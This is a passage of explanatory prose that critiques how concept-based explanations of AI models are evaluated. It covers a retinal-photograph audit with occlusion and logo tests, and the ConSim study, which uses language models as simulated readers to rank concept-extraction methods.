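The result for vessels may be weaker than it looks. The researchers divided each photograph into only about seven regions, and vessels run through most of the retina, so covering more vessels usually means covering more of the photograph. The output may change because of the larger covered area. A control would be to cover areas of equal size, some with many vessels and some with few, and compare the outputs.

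Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs, which should make no difference. Adding a date barely changed the outlining system's explanations for the optic disc, with an overlap of 0.96 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical. Adding the logo reduced the overlap to 0.45 in one dataset. The study's high "fidelity" figure, an R² of 0.85, measures how well a second, simpler model predicts the way an output changes when regions are blacked out. An output that changed predictably in response to the wrong regions could score just as well. Neither system made a diagnosis in this study, so the audit doesn't test whether any diagnosis depends on the concepts.

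Another test is whether an explanation helps its reader predict the model's answers. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as the readers because testing thousands of combinations on people would cost too much. The reader sees the concepts that matter for each class and, in most versions, some example texts with the classifier's answers. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts without explanations, which would give the answers away.

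Non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds activations by only adding parts together, produced the best concepts across 24,560 settings. SAEs and one other method tied for second, although Poché and colleagues think current SAEs would have done better than the older type they tested. Two classical methods ranked below giving the reader no explanation. One of them, singular value decomposition, does well on several common measures of faithfulness, so preserving a model's information is evidently not enough to make its behaviour understandable. Two other language models produced similar rankings. The researchers acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

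Explanations clearly helped only when the researchers hid the names of the classes, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class 0". With the real names, the reader apparently ignored the concepts and classified the texts itself. The gain with hidden names is hard to interpret. If the explanation for Class 0 lists words such as "surgery" and "hospital", the reader can guess that the class means surgeons, and its predictions will improve even if the classifier relies on the word "he". Scoring the reader only on texts that the classifier gets wrong would be a stricter test, because knowing the right occupation doesn't help on those texts.
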